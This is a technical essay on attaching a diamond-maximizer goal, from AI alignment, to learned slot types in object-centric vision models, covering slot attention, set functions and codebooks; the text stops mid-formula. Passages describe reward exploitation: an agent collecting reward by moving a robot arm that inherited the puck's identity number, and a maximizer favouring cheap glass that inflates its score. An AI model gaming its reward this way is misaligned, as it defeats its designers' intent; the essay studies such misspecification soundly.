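# Whether a goal can be attached to a learned object slot type

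## The diamond maximizer and the untyped slot

In object-centric learning, a neural network learns to describe a scene as a set of separate vectors called slots, ideally one per object. Given a picture of a cube and a ball on a table, the network should produce one slot for the cube, one for the ball and perhaps one for the table, without anyone outlining or naming the objects for it. Researchers in robotics and planning use slots because plans are mostly about objects rather than pixels.

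Goals are mostly about kinds of things. Someone who wants as much diamond as possible does not care which diamonds they get. A slot describes one object in one scene, so to give a slot-based system a goal like that, a designer needs a slot type, a category that slots from many scenes can share. It is far from obvious that a learned set of slots contains anything that could serve as a type. A thought experiment from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, shows what such a goal would require of a model.

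### The diamond maximizer

In *Diamond maximizer*, the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) asked for a program that would make as much diamond as possible, given a computer larger than is physically possible. He wrote the article for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles on mathematics and AI alignment whose alignment pages are now on the forum LessWrong. He chose diamond because physics gives it a sharp definition. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom is any nucleus of six protons with any number of neutrons. If it is still hard to give a machine a goal this simple, then the complexity of human values is not the only reason it is hard to give them to a machine.

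The "unreflective" diamond maximizer is a simplified version that also removes most of the other possible difficulties. It runs on a computer outside the physical world it acts on, and it meets no other agents that could model it. This plausibly leaves ontology identification, the problem of connecting a goal to whatever model of the world the agent has.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a longer companion article, divides this problem into two difficulties. The first is that we may be wrong about what the world is made of. For example, a carbon atom contains six protons and some neutrons, protons are made of quarks, and something unknown may underlie quarks. The second is that we may know what diamond is but have no idea how to find it inside the agent's model. This second difficulty is more pressing for slots. The article illustrates it with AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers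 every program that could be producing its sensory input and gives most weight to the programs that have predicted best. The designers know that such a program's outputs are predictions of what the webcam will show, but they know nothing about how the program works inside. It may contain an atom-by-atom model of the world, but there is no general rule for getting a number of diamonds from its code. A goal defined over the outputs alone would produce an agent that puts pictures of diamonds in front of its own webcam.

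Suppose instead that the model were easier to read. In the example on Arbital, the model represents the world as a collection of little tokens, one per atom, and each token begins with an integer for the type of object. Carbon is type 6. After the integer comes a list of the other atoms to which this one is bonded. A carbon atom inside a diamond then appears as a 6 followed by a list of exactly four other 6-objects, and the goal is a matter of counting. Write $\tau_i$ for the type of object $i$ and $B_i$ for its list of bonded neighbours:

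$$U=\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\tau_i=6]\cdot \mathbf{1}\big[\,|\{j\in B_i:\tau_j=6\}|=4\,\big]$$

Each bracket is 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise, so $U$ is the number of atoms that are part of a diamond. The formula needs a list of objects and a list of bonds, but it depends most on the type field $\tau$, because without it there is nothing to count.

As the article says, this example is unrealistic. A programmer wrote the types by hand, and they would stop fitting the world as soon as the agent needed nuclear physics to explain its observations. The article calls repairing this mismatch utility rebinding. In a more hopeful version, the agent learns the types. Suppose it builds its models in a rich language of objects, causal relations and "hierarchical categories of similarity". The simplest model that predicts its observations might already contain diamond as a natural category,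 under an arbitrary number such as Arbital's "Category #803,844". Nobody would know the number in advance, but the designers would know where the list of categories is and how to search it. They could look for the category whose members have the right structure, or the one that causes pictures of diamonds.

One commenter under the article thought the difficulty was partly an artefact of the toy goal. Diamond is so easy to define that it tempts people to write down a model of the world and point at the diamond in it, which the commenter regarded as an obvious dead end for any real goal and nearly as obvious a one for diamond. Whatever process taught the agent a concept in the first place could presumably teach it again under new physics. This seems a fair criticism of hand-written types. It leaves the hope for a learned category standing, and in a way leans on it, since a concept that the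 agent has learned from perception still has to be somewhere in the agent before a goal can refer to it. (The commenter also granted that there is a real problem about getting agents to care about things in the world.)

### Slot attention, step by step

Many networks that learn to split a scene into objects use slot attention, the procedure described in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020). An ordinary convolutional network first turns an image into $N$ feature vectors $x_1,\dots,x_N$, one for each small patch. Each vector includes a code for the patch's position. Slot attention then converts these vectors into $K$ slots. The user picks $K$, usually a little above the largest number of objects expected.

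It begins with noise. The algorithm draws all $K$ starting slots independently from the same Gaussian distribution, whose mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ it learns in training:

$$s_j\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma)),\qquad j=1,\dots,K$$

Next it scores every patch against every slot. Three learned linear maps $k$, $q$ and $v$ bring patches and slots to a common dimension $D$, and the score is a dot product. A softmax then turns the scores into shares:

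$$M_{ij}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\,k(x_i)\cdot q(s_j),\qquad A_{ij}=\frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}e^{M_{il}}}$$

The slots compete because the sum in the denominator runs over slots. Their shares of each patch add up to one, so one slot's share can grow only if another's shrinks. If three slots score 2, 0 and 0 on a patch, the first gets about 79% of it and the other two about 11% each. Ordinary attention normalises over the inputs instead, which would let every slot attend to the same cube. When Locatello and colleagues tried that, performance fell significantly on both of their tasks.

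Each slot then takes a weighted average of the patches it has won, and a small recurrent network (a gated recurrent unit, or GRU) uses the average to revise the slot:

$$u_j=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{A_{ij}}{\sum_{l=1}^{N}A_{lj}}\,v(x_i),\qquad s_j\leftarrow \mathrm{GRU}(s_j,u_j)$$

The same GRU, with the same weights, updates every slot. The full algorithm adds some normalisation and an optional further layer, also shared. The revised slots go back to the scoring step, and during training this cycle runs three times. In the first round a slot typically still covers parts of several objects, but by the second the slots have mostly separated.

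So far nothing tells the network what a good division of the scene would be. That comes from reconstruction. A decoder turns each slot separately into a picture $\hat{I}_j$ and a mask $m_j$ that gives the slot's share of each pixel, with the shares at every pixel adding up to one. The network adds the masked pictures together and compares the result with the original image $I$:

$$\mathcal{L}=\Big\lVert I-\sum_{j=1}^{K}m_j\odot\hat{I}_j\Big\rVert^2$$

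averaged over pixels. A slot in these experiments is only 64 numbers, so it pays to spend each one on something that a few numbers can describe, and a single object is often such a thing. *More Structure, Not More Capacity* (2026), a study of robots learning by imitation, has a concrete picture of the outcome. There, 196 image patches go to seven slots. In one example the largest slot takes 122 patches of table, while much smaller ones settle on the cube and the marker that shows where the cube should go.

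The model divides simple scenes very well. On computer-rendered scenes of up to six simple solids (the CLEVR6 dataset), it scored 98.8% on the adjusted Rand index, which measures how closely the masks match the true outlines. Random grouping scores 0% and a perfect match 100%. Locatello and colleagues left the background out of the comparison.

They also caution that slot attention "does not know about objects per-se", which matters a good deal for anyone who hopes to find diamonds this way. It groups features, and the training task alone determines whether the groups are objects, colours or regions of the image. The procedure is related to soft k-means, a standard clustering method, with the slots as cluster centres. On Tetrominoes, a dataset of small block shapes, one of five training runs cut the images into stripes. Reconstruction error was much higher in that run, so the failure was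 easy to spot, but the algorithm still allows a slot to hold a stripe instead of an object of any type.

### What the order of the slots carries

Locatello and colleagues prove a short proposition about order. Let $X$ be the list of patches, $S$ the list of starting slots, and $\pi_i$ and $\pi_s$ any reshuffling of each. Then

$$\mathrm{SlotAttention}(\pi_i X,\ \pi_s S)=\pi_s\,\mathrm{SlotAttention}(X,S)$$

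Reordering the patches does not change the final slots, because patches enter the update only through sums, which do not depend on order. This property is called permutation invariance. Reordering the starting slots reorders the final slots in the same way, because every slot goes through the same operations with the same weights and the softmax denominator is also a sum. This property is called permutation equivariance.

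The proposition concerns only the order of the list of patches, and the network still has access to where things are in the image through the position codes. The proposition also doesn't guarantee the same slots from a fresh random draw, which may well divide a crowded scene differently.

A slot's index cannot serve as a label for its contents. For any given image, the starting slots are independent draws from one distribution, so every ordering of them is equally likely, and the same is true of the final slots. If one slot out of seven ends up with the diamond, the chance that it is slot 3 is one in seven, whatever the image shows. More training cannot change this, because it adjusts only parameters that all the slots share. Slot 3 in one scene therefore has no connection to slot 3 in the next. Even the background, which is in every picture, has no fixed slot. Most of the trained models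 spread it over all the slots, and the one model in a batch of five that learned to give it its own slot put it in a random one.

The effect can be seen in video. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Temporal Consistency in Video Object-Centric Learning*, divided each frame of real-world clips into slots independently. Scored frame by frame, this method did about as well as SlotContrast, a model that passes its slots from one frame to the next (41.7 against 41.9 on the adjusted Rand index). Scored on whole clips, which requires the same slot to stay on the same object, it dropped to 12.1 against SlotContrast's 32.1, because it still found the objects in every frame but their slot numbers changed between frames.

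This is not hard to fix within a clip. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) starts each frame's slots from the final slots of the previous frame, and Li and colleagues found that this copying did as well as SlotContrast's learned predictor. But the fix only preserves the identity of a particular object. It establishes that the stone in slot 3 is the same one that was there a moment ago, but doesn't establish whether that stone and another in a different clip are both diamonds.

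Another repair is to stop drawing every slot's starting value from the same distribution. *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (2025) learns a separate starting value for each slot and keeps it fixed after training, so that slots stop trading places between predictions. A slot's index could then come to mean something, and there is a little evidence about what it might mean. *Learning to Compose* (2024) reused one set of starting values across many scenes and grouped the resulting slots by index. One group held mostly backgrounds, and another tended to hold objects in the lower part of the picture. These regularities are weak and concern an object's role or place in the image, and none of them appears to correspond to a kind of object.

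Locatello and colleagues wanted slots without types, unlike capsules, an earlier design in which units specialise in particular kinds of object. They suggest that such specialisation could harm generalisation. Because any slot can hold any object, a user can add more slots without retraining. A model trained with seven slots on scenes of up to six objects still segmented scenes of up to ten when given eleven slots. Slots with separately learned starting values can't be added without retraining, and they also made object discovery worse. For comparison, Locatello and colleagues trained a plain network that wrote its slots in a fixed order, and it scored only 60.4% on CLEVR6. They blame the ordering, but that network also lacked competition between slots, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

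A goal like the diamond maximizer's gives a further reason to prefer untyped slots. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), a long survey of how networks might represent objects, considers "category slots", each reserved for one category. A model with category slots cannot represent two objects of the same category at once. The goal could be attached to the diamond slot, but the model could never represent a second diamond, and the agent's only purpose is to have more of them. Untyped, exchangeable slots can hold as many diamonds as there are slots, but they don't mark which objects are diamonds.

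The vectors may well contain information about each object's type. In a second experiment, Locatello and colleagues trained a small classifier, with the same weights for every slot, to predict each object's shape, colour, material and size. It reached an average precision of 94.3% on scenes of up to ten objects, ignoring position errors. But that network was trained on labels for every object in its training images, and the labels shaped the slots as well as the classifier. A network trained only on reconstruction has no such labels. Its vectors all share one format, with no component set aside for the kind of thing each one describes. The diamond maximizer's formula needs a type $\tau_i$ for every object, and slot attention supplies only the vector $s_i$.

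## Writing a goal over an unordered set of slots

Slots come in no particular order, but a goal does not need one. The diamond maximizer's formula is a sum over objects, and a sum has the same value whichever object comes first. Suppose a designer has a type classifier $c(s)$, which gives the probability that slot $s$ holds a diamond, and a second function $m(s)$, which estimates the amount of material in it. The goal is then

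$$U(S)=\sum_{j=1}^{K}c(s_j)\,m(s_j)$$

Setting $m$ to 1 for every slot makes $U$ the expected number of diamonds. The lack of a type is an obstacle, unlike the lack of an order, because the formula assumes that somebody can supply $c$. It also assumes that $m$ is accurate and that each object has exactly one slot.

### Functions that ignore order

A sum can look like a convenient special case, but it is close to the general one. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, proved that a function $f$ of a set ignores order if and only if one can write it as

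$$f(X)=\rho\Big(\sum_{x\in X}\phi(x)\Big)$$

Here $\phi$ maps each element to a number or vector independently of the others, and $\rho$ takes only their total as input. In the diamond goal, $\phi(s)$ is $c(s)\,m(s)$ and $\rho$ returns the total unchanged.

The theorem holds when the elements come from a countable universe, meaning that all the possible elements can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The proof gives element number $n$ the value $4^{-n}$ and adds up the values of the elements in the set. The base-4 digits of the total show which elements are in the set, so $\rho$ only has to look up the answer for that set. Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2021) point out in *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* that no real computer could run this construction, because an element with a large number changes the total by less than any hardware can detect.

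Slots are vectors of real numbers, so their universe is uncountable. For that case, Zaheer and colleagues proved the result only for sets of a fixed size, which includes the slots of a model with a fixed number of them. The survey *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) states that, for fixed-size sets of vectors, functions of this form can approximate any continuous function that ignores order as closely as desired. Wagstaff and colleagues showed that, for sets of up to $M$ real numbers and continuous $\phi$ and $\rho$, the total must have at least $M$ dimensions to represent every continuous function that ignores order. With even one dimension fewer, the best approximation of some functions has the same worst-case error as a constant. The diamond goal needs only one dimension because it is a plain sum.

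None of this produces a classifier, because the theorem guarantees only that a suitable $\phi$ exists for any goal that ignores order, not that anyone can learn it. An experiment in *Deep Sets* is mildly encouraging about learning it. Zaheer and colleagues trained a network on sets of up to ten images of handwritten digits and gave it only the sum of each set. It then added up sets of as many as fifty images much more accurately than recurrent networks, which read the images as a sequence. So a designer might be able to train $c$ on the number of diamonds in each scene, without marking which objects they are, though somebody would still have to know the number. Small errors also accumulate as sets grow. The best classifiers misread about one such digit in a hundred, so the chance of at least one misreading among fifty is $1-0.99^{50}$, or about 40%, and the network's measured error was close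 to that.

### Counting diamonds and glass

In a scene with three diamonds and a piece of glass, the classifier might give the diamonds 0.95, 0.90 and 0.90, and the glass 0.20. The expected count of diamonds is then 2.95, which is close to 3 only because two errors nearly cancel. The diamonds' scores fall short by 0.25 in total, and the glass adds 0.20.

Now suppose the model describes one of the 0.90 diamonds with two slots, each scoring 0.90. The count rises to 3.85, although nobody has made a diamond. If the two 0.90 diamonds instead share one slot, the count falls to 2.05. The table compares counting with summing mass, assuming every object weighs one gram.

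| Scene | Count | Mass (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Three diamonds, one piece of glass, one slot each | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| One diamond divided between two slots | 3.85 | 2.95 |
| Two diamonds in one slot | 2.05 | 2.95 |
| Two slots that each cover the whole of one diamond | 3.85 | 3.85 |
| A hundred pieces of glass and no diamonds | 20 | 20 |

Mass is also closer to the original goal, which counted carbon atoms rather than gems. Using mass removes the errors from clean splits and merges, provided that $m$ measures only the part of the object that its slot covers and that a partial diamond scores the same as a whole one. It also avoids another problem with counting. A count can never exceed the number of slots, so a counting agent has no reason to make more diamonds once every slot holds one.

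Summing mass still counts a one-gram diamond twice if two slots each describe the whole diamond. A slot that mixes materials causes a larger error. If one gram of diamond and the nine grams of gold around it share a slot with a score of 0.90, that slot adds nine grams to $U$, though only one gram is diamond. The mass $m$ is also a guess, because a camera does not show mass. It would have to be estimated from visible size, so a hollow object might count as much as a solid one.

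The hundred pieces of glass are the most serious case. If the classifier is well calibrated, one in five objects that score 0.20 in the training scenes is a diamond, but nobody chose those objects for their effect on $U$. An agent that maximises $U$ does choose objects for that effect, so calibration does not justify the glass's total of 20. The agent will prefer glass whenever a piece takes less than two-ninths of the resources needed to make a diamond that scores 0.90. A cut-off that ignores every slot below 0.5 would exclude this glass, but the agent would then look for the object that takes the fewest resources to make and scores just above 0.5.

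### How trained models split and merge objects

On photographs, trained models split some objects across several slots and combine others in a single slot. The clearest evidence concerns DINOSAUR, which *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022) introduced. It uses slot attention, but its decoder reconstructs each patch's features from a pretrained vision network instead of the pixels. Those features vary little within an object, which helps the slots find objects in photographs, where pixel reconstruction fails.

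One can test such a model against two sets of true masks, one with a mask for each object and one with a mask for each class, such as all the people in the picture together. The usual measure is mean best overlap, which finds the predicted mask that best fits each true mask, divides the area the two share by the total area they cover, and averages the results. *When Slots Compete* (Chatzisavvas, Rigas et al., 2026) lists DINOSAUR's scores. On the PASCAL VOC photographs, it scores 44.0 for objects and 51.2 for classes. On COCO, whose pictures are more crowded, it scores 32.3 and 38.8. On average, its slots therefore fit all the members of a class together better than they fit a single object.

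The strength of this tendency depends on the decoder. The figures above come from DINOSAUR's transformer decoder, which reconstructs the features jointly from all the slots. With a simpler decoder that treats each slot separately, the two VOC scores are 39.5 and 40.9, so most of the gap disappears, but both scores are lower. For a diamond goal, a slot that gathers all the diamonds in a picture is probably easy to classify, but it counts as only one diamond.

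Several slots can also compete for the same object, which is the problem that Chatzisavvas and colleagues set out to repair. Their method compares the attention maps of each pair of slots. If $p_n$ and $q_n$ are the two slots' shares of patch $n$, their overlap is

$$\frac{\sum_n p_nq_n}{\sum_n (p_n+q_n-p_nq_n)}$$

The method takes the pair with the largest overlap and replaces it with one slot, a weighted average in which the slot with more of the picture has more weight. It repeats this until no pair exceeds a threshold. (MetaSlot, by contrast, removes duplicate slots with the help of learned prototypes.)

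All the slots' shares of a patch add up to one, so under this formula the overlap between two slots is at most one third (0.25/0.75), which occurs when they divide every patch of a diamond equally. Two slots that cleanly take the left and right halves have an overlap of zero, so the method does not merge them. When counting objects, merging therefore handles duplicates but misses clean splits, which summing mass can handle. Summing mass fails on duplicates, so a designer could in principle use both.

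With merging during training, DINOSAUR's scores on VOC rose to 47.8 for objects and 55.3 for classes. The gap between them stayed about the same, as one might expect from an operation that only joins slots. There are exceptions, such as a picture in which one DINOSAUR slot held two people and part of a boat, but the model trained with merging gave the people separate slots. Chatzisavvas and colleagues do not report the adjusted Rand index, on which slot attention did so well in simple scenes, because it favours divisions that are too coarse. Merging raised it from 32.24 to 64.11 on one synthetic dataset. A high score on that index is therefore weak evidence that a model's slots are fit for counting.

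Merging also affected the type. When Chatzisavvas and colleagues trained a small classifier on the frozen slots, merging raised its accuracy at naming the object from 80.5% to 83.0%. In one photograph of a dog, the original slot scored 18% for dog and 44% for sheep, while the merged slot scored 67% for dog and 17% for sheep. This is a problem for the mass formula, which works only if a part scores the same as the whole. A diamond divided between two slots might score 0.40 in each instead of 0.90, and so lose more than half its weight in $U$.

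### Bonds between slots

So far $c$ has looked at one slot at a time. "A carbon atom bonded to four other carbon atoms" is a fact about five atoms, and a function of one slot cannot check it unless that slot already contains information about its neighbours. If each slot held an atom, a designer could write

$$n_i=\sum_{j\neq i}c_C(s_j)\,b(s_i,s_j),\qquad U=\sum_i c_C(s_i)\,g(n_i)$$

where $c_C$ is the probability that a slot holds a carbon atom, $b$ is the probability that two slots share a bond, and $g$ tests whether the number of carbon neighbours is four. The order of the slots still doesn't matter. The uncertainty does, because four neighbours that each score 0.95 add up to 3.8, and a strict test for four would reject every diamond. A looser $g$ has to draw the line somewhere between 3.8 and the three carbon neighbours of an atom in graphite.

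Wagstaff and colleagues place such functions in a family called Janossy pooling, which applies one function to every ordered group of $k$ elements and averages the results. Deep Sets is the case $k=1$. They compare it to judging a recipe one ingredient at a time, which would never reveal that garlic and vanilla clash. Larger groups capture more interactions but take more computation. Twenty atoms form 380 ordered pairs and 1,860,480 ordered groups of five. A bond involves only two atoms, so the diamond formula can work with pairs and add up the results for each atom. Self-attention, the main operation in transformers, also compares elements in pairs.

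In theory $k=1$ is enough, because the total can encode the whole set and $\rho$ can recover every atom from it. But $\rho$ would then have to learn all the relations by itself, and Wagstaff and colleagues cite a suggestion that this makes such models hard to train on tasks that depend on relations.

A slot model that takes camera images as input has a different problem. Its slots hold gems rather than atoms, so the four bonds appear nowhere in its representation. As a result, $c$ can use only the visible differences between diamonds and glass, which is why glass scores 0.20 in the example rather than zero.

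### Goals about one object and goals about a kind

Researchers have already built agents that pursue goals over sets of object vectors. Most of these goals concern the state of particular objects.

In the most direct approach, the designer shows the agent a picture of the result. Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke (2026), in *Slot-MPC*, turn a goal image into slots and use a learned model to predict which slots a simulated robot's actions would produce. A standard algorithm, Hungarian matching, pairs the predicted slots $\hat{s}$ with the goal slots $s^G$ so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. The planner then adjusts the actions to reduce

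$$J=\sum_j\big\lVert \hat{s}_{\pi(j)}-s^G_j\big\rVert^2$$

where $\pi$ is the pairing. The matching takes care of the missing order, and no type appears anywhere.

The robot stacked two blocks in 42% of fifty trials and put a square nut on a rod in 22%. When a single vector for the whole scene replaced the slots, these figures fell to 20% and 4%. The planner's first guess comes from a policy that imitates expert demonstrations, and without that policy the planner failed every time. The policy alone succeeded in 36% and 18% of trials, so planning added only three successes on the block task and two on the nut task.

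Slots seem to help in reaching a pictured arrangement, but a picture cannot express the diamond maximizer's goal. $J$ is lowest when every slot matches the goal image, including the slots for the background and the robot's own arm. If the image shows three diamonds, adding a fourth raises $J$. DINO-WM (2025), one of the methods that Spieler and colleagues compare with theirs, has the same limitation because it also plans towards a goal image. It uses 196 patch vectors in place of four slots, and it failed in all their full-length trials. Spieler and colleagues suggest text as a future way to specify goals.

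SMORL, an earlier agent from *Self-Supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-Centric Representations* (Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius, 2020), works on one object at a time. Its object vectors come from SCALOR, a network that, unlike slot attention, keeps an object's appearance separate from its position. A goal consists of one appearance and one target position. The reward function finds the object whose appearance is closest to the goal's. If the difference in appearance is below a threshold, the agent's reward is higher the nearer that object is to the target; otherwise the agent receives a fixed penalty.

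This goal falls between one about an individual and one about a type. The designer means a particular puck on the table, but the reward function identifies it only by appearance, so any object that looked the same would do. That made little difference in the experiments, where the pucks had different colours and their appearance vectors formed well-separated clusters. The threshold is still a simple type classifier, but the goal is not about a type, because only the closest match earns reward and a second matching puck at the target would add nothing.

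Zadaianchuk and colleagues had first tried to refer to the individual object directly, through the identity number that SCALOR gives each object and keeps across frames. The agent learned to hold the robot's arm exactly over the puck. SCALOR then transferred the puck's number to the arm, and the agent collected its reward by moving the arm to the target while the puck stayed where it was. This required only that the reward depended on the number and that the number could move without the puck. A diamond goal could be exploited in the same way if a slot could switch from one object to another as easily.

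Goals stated in words come closest to being about a type. *Deep Sets for Generalization in RL* (Karch, Colas et al., 2020) presents an agent for a two-dimensional world with goals such as "grasp red cat". One shared network takes each object in turn as input, together with the agent's body and the goal, and estimates whether that object satisfies the goal. A second network combines these estimates with a logical OR, so the agent succeeds by grasping any red cat.

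Karch and colleagues treat the OR as equivalent to taking the largest score, which makes it much harder to inflate than a sum. It stays at 0.90 if a cat with that score occupies two slots, and at 0.20 for a hundred objects that score 0.20 each. Its value also cannot exceed one, so it suits an agent that has to grasp a cat but not one that should make as much diamond as possible. Replacing the OR with a sum would give the diamond goal, whose score splits and glass can inflate.

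Karch and colleagues also gave the shared network pairs of objects, for goals such as grasping whatever was to the right of a dog. On goals not seen in training, the reward network reached an F1 score (which penalises both false alarms and misses, with a maximum of 1) of 0.97 for pairs and 0.94 for single objects. A learned reward can therefore combine types and relations, at least in a small artificial world.

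The programmers supplied the object types, rather than having the agent learn them from perception. Each object's description contains a code with 32 positions, one for each kind of thing in the world, with the position for that object's kind set to 1. Nothing in the description marks an object as an animal or a plant, so the network has to learn from a simulated partner's descriptions which of the 32 kinds count as animals. But the type "cat" is given from the start, like the 6 that marks carbon in Arbital's example. Karch and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have to supply these features, and they suggest that learned object representations could one day replace them. A slot from a model that learns such representations would not include the 32 positions.

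## Codebooks that give each slot a type number

In the artificial world that Karch and colleagues built, programmers gave every object a code for its kind. With a codebook, such codes come from training instead. A codebook is a list of vectors learned from the slots of many scenes, and each slot gets the index number of the nearest entry. If the slots for diamonds were all nearest to entry 17, a designer could write "entry 17" into the goal, much as Arbital's example uses type 6 for carbon.

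### Nearest codes and cells

Researchers call this technique vector quantization. The codebook contains $E$ codes $e_1,\dots,e_E$, each a vector of the same length as a slot, and the type number of a slot $s$ is

$$k(s)=\arg\min_{k}\lVert s-e_k\rVert$$

This rule divides slot space into cells, one for each code. A cell contains all the points that are closer to its code than to any other. A slot type is then a cell, and the diamond goal becomes

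$$U(S)=\sum_{j=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[k(s_j)=17]\;m(s_j)$$

The cells fill the whole space, so every slot gets some code, even a slot for something unlike anything in the training scenes. Suppose slots had only two components, with the code for diamond at (1, 0) and the code for glass at (4, 0). A slot at (2, 0) counts as diamond, which seems reasonable. A slot at (2, 50) also counts as diamond, although it is about fifty units from both codes, because the diamond code is nearer by a few hundredths. A designer could reject slots beyond some distance from their nearest code, but would then have to choose that distance.

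A code also gives no partial scores, so the piece of glass that scored 0.20 with a graded classifier now scores either 0 or 1. If glass falls just inside the diamond cell, a hundred pieces of glass count as a hundred diamonds.

The codes start at random positions and move during training. Kim, Kim and Kwak (2024), in *Bootstrapping Top-down Information for Self-modulating Slot Attention*, train theirs with the loss

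$$\mathcal{L}_{VQ}=\sum_{j}\big\lVert \mathrm{sg}(s_j)-e_{k(s_j)}\big\rVert^2$$

where sg, for "stop gradient", means that training treats the slot as fixed. The loss therefore moves the code towards the slot and leaves the slot where it is. If a code at (1, 0) is nearest to a slot at (2, 0), one step might move it to (1.1, 0). After many such steps, each code lies near the average of the slots in its cell, as in k-means clustering.

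This loss measures distance in slot space and has no term for an object's kind. A slot has to contain whatever helps to reconstruct the picture, which can include an object's colour, size and position. Two diamonds at opposite ends of a table may be further apart in slot space than a diamond and a piece of glass in the same spot. In that case, the codebook could well sort objects by position.

Some codes may also go unused. A code that is never the nearest to any slot never moves, so it tends to stay unused, and in bad cases a handful of codes end up with all the slots. The usual check is perplexity. If $p_k$ is the fraction of slots that get code $k$, then

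$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big)$$

Perplexity measures how evenly a model uses its codes. Four equally common codes have a perplexity of 4, but if one code gets 97% of the slots and the others get 1% each, the perplexity falls to about 1.2. Kim and colleagues use perplexity to choose the size of the codebook. On the COCO photographs, it was 176.9 with 256 codes, 253.9 with 512 and 242.8 with 1,024, so they chose 512. High perplexity doesn't show that the codes represent kinds of object, because a codebook that sorted slots by their position in the picture could score just as well as one that sorted them by kind.

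### CoSA and the choice of a starting point

Slot attention draws every starting slot from one Gaussian distribution. In *Grounded Object-Centric Learning*, Kori, Locatello and colleagues (2024) replace it with a separate Gaussian for each code. They call their method conditional slot attention (CoSA) and the list of codes with their Gaussians the "grounded slot dictionary". They intend each entry to come to represent a type of object.

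CoSA first estimates how many slots a picture needs. It takes the patch features $z$ without their position codes, so that two copies of an object look alike wherever they are, and computes the matrix $zz^{\top}$, which compares every patch with every other. The eigenvectors of this matrix are patterns of similar patches, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ measures how strong its pattern is. A large object produces a large eigenvalue, and so do several copies of a smaller one. If $\lambda_s$ is the largest eigenvalue apart from the background's, the number of slots is

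$$K=1+\sum_{i\ge 2}\left\lceil\frac{\lfloor\lambda_i\rfloor}{\lambda_s}\right\rceil$$

Suppose the background has an eigenvalue of 40 and the other patterns have 12, 7.5, 3.2 and 0.6. Rounding down gives 12, 7, 3 and 0. Dividing by 12 and rounding up gives 1, 1, 1 and 0, so CoSA uses four slots. Kori and colleagues intend the ratio to allow for repeated objects. But in the printed formula, no ratio can exceed one when the background has the largest eigenvalue, so a pattern that three identical diamonds share would add only one slot.

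The estimated number of slots differs from the true number by 2.06 on average on CLEVR, whose scenes need at most eleven slots, including one for the background. The error is much smaller on Objects Room (0.32) and Tetrominoes (0.02), but Tetrominoes is an easy test because every picture contains exactly three shapes. If a goal depends on the number of diamonds, two missing slots could leave two diamonds uncounted.

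The next step is the lookup. CoSA projects the patch features onto the strongest patterns, which gives one summary vector per pattern, and finds the nearest code for each summary. Code $i$ comes with its own Gaussian, whose mean and spread CoSA learns in training, and the starting slot is a draw from it:

$$s^{0}\sim\mathcal{N}\big(\mu_i,\ \mathrm{diag}(\sigma_i^2)\big)$$

Ordinary slot attention then takes over, so the code determines only where a slot starts. CoSA chooses the code before the slot exists, from a pattern in the image as a whole, and passes on only the code's index. Nothing compares the slot with its code during the rounds of competition. A slot that starts from the diamond Gaussian is presumably more likely to win the diamond's patches, but another slot can still win them. The first slot might then settle on the glass next to the diamond, and a goal that relied on its code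 would count the glass as a diamond. A designer cannot check a finished slot by looking it up in the codebook again, because CoSA's codes describe patterns of image features rather than slots.

Kori and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data, the average starting slot for an object matches the average of its true slots. The proof assumes that the dictionary has enough entries and that no objects exist beyond those in the training data. The result applies only to averages, so it guarantees nothing about any individual slot.

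### What CoSA's codes stand for

CoSA divides scenes into objects slightly better than slot attention. The usual score is foreground ARI, the adjusted Rand index calculated only over pixels that belong to objects. On CLEVR, CoSA scores 0.96 and slot attention 0.93. On COCO, CoSA scores 0.32 and DINOSAUR 0.28. (An appendix lists 0.36 for CoSA on COCO, without explaining the difference.) These scores measure the quality of the masks, so a model could score well even if its codes were meaningless.

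A test of transfer between tasks gives more direct evidence about the codes. Kori and colleagues trained models to add the two handwritten digits in a picture, then retrained only the last part of each model, on a small set of examples, to subtract one digit from the other. The version of CoSA that finds the nearest code by ordinary distance got 60% of the subtractions right. The version that compares angles, which had the best masks on CLEVR and COCO, got 37%, and slot attention got 11%. We would expect this pattern if CoSA had learned something reusable about each digit. CoSA's advantage was smaller on pictures of solid shapes, where the models had to sort scenes by rules such as "a large cube and a large cylinder". Its best transfer scores there were 46% against 32% in one direction and 73% against 70% in the other. All these models learned from labels for the original task, so the test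 can't show what a codebook would learn from pictures alone.

Kori and colleagues grouped the slots from a hundred pictures by code and looked at them to find out what individual codes stood for. On Bitmoji, a set of cartoon faces, code 7 went to cheeks, code 14 to foreheads and headwear, code 25 to eyes and code 55 to facial hair. These categories are consistent, but they are parts of a face, because each picture contains only one face for the model to divide among its several slots. A model trained on close-ups of single gems might likewise learn codes for facets and edges, with no code for the whole gem to which the goal could be attached. On photographs of real faces, the codes were less distinct and grouped "some similar-looking regions together". Kori and colleagues warn that the meanings are "completely subjective and assigned by observation".

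The COCO results include more promising examples. In each of five pictures, two objects got the same code while keeping separate slots, which is what a goal about diamonds needs. In a video of a camel, from a dataset the model had not trained on, one code kept going to the camel and another to the background. But these examples were selected, so they don't show how often two objects of a kind share a code, or how often a code goes to the wrong object.

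### Codes for finished slots

Kim and colleagues apply their codebook after slot attention finishes, so the code does describe what a slot holds. Their model starts from DINOSAUR and uses the codes to improve its slots in a second pass.

In the first pass, slot attention runs as usual, and each slot $s_k$ gets its nearest code. A small network turns the code into a list of multipliers $m^c_k$, one for each component of the patch features. The slot's attention map $a_k$, which records how much of each patch it took, supplies a second list with one multiplier per patch:

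$$m^s_k=1+(a_k-\bar a_k)$$

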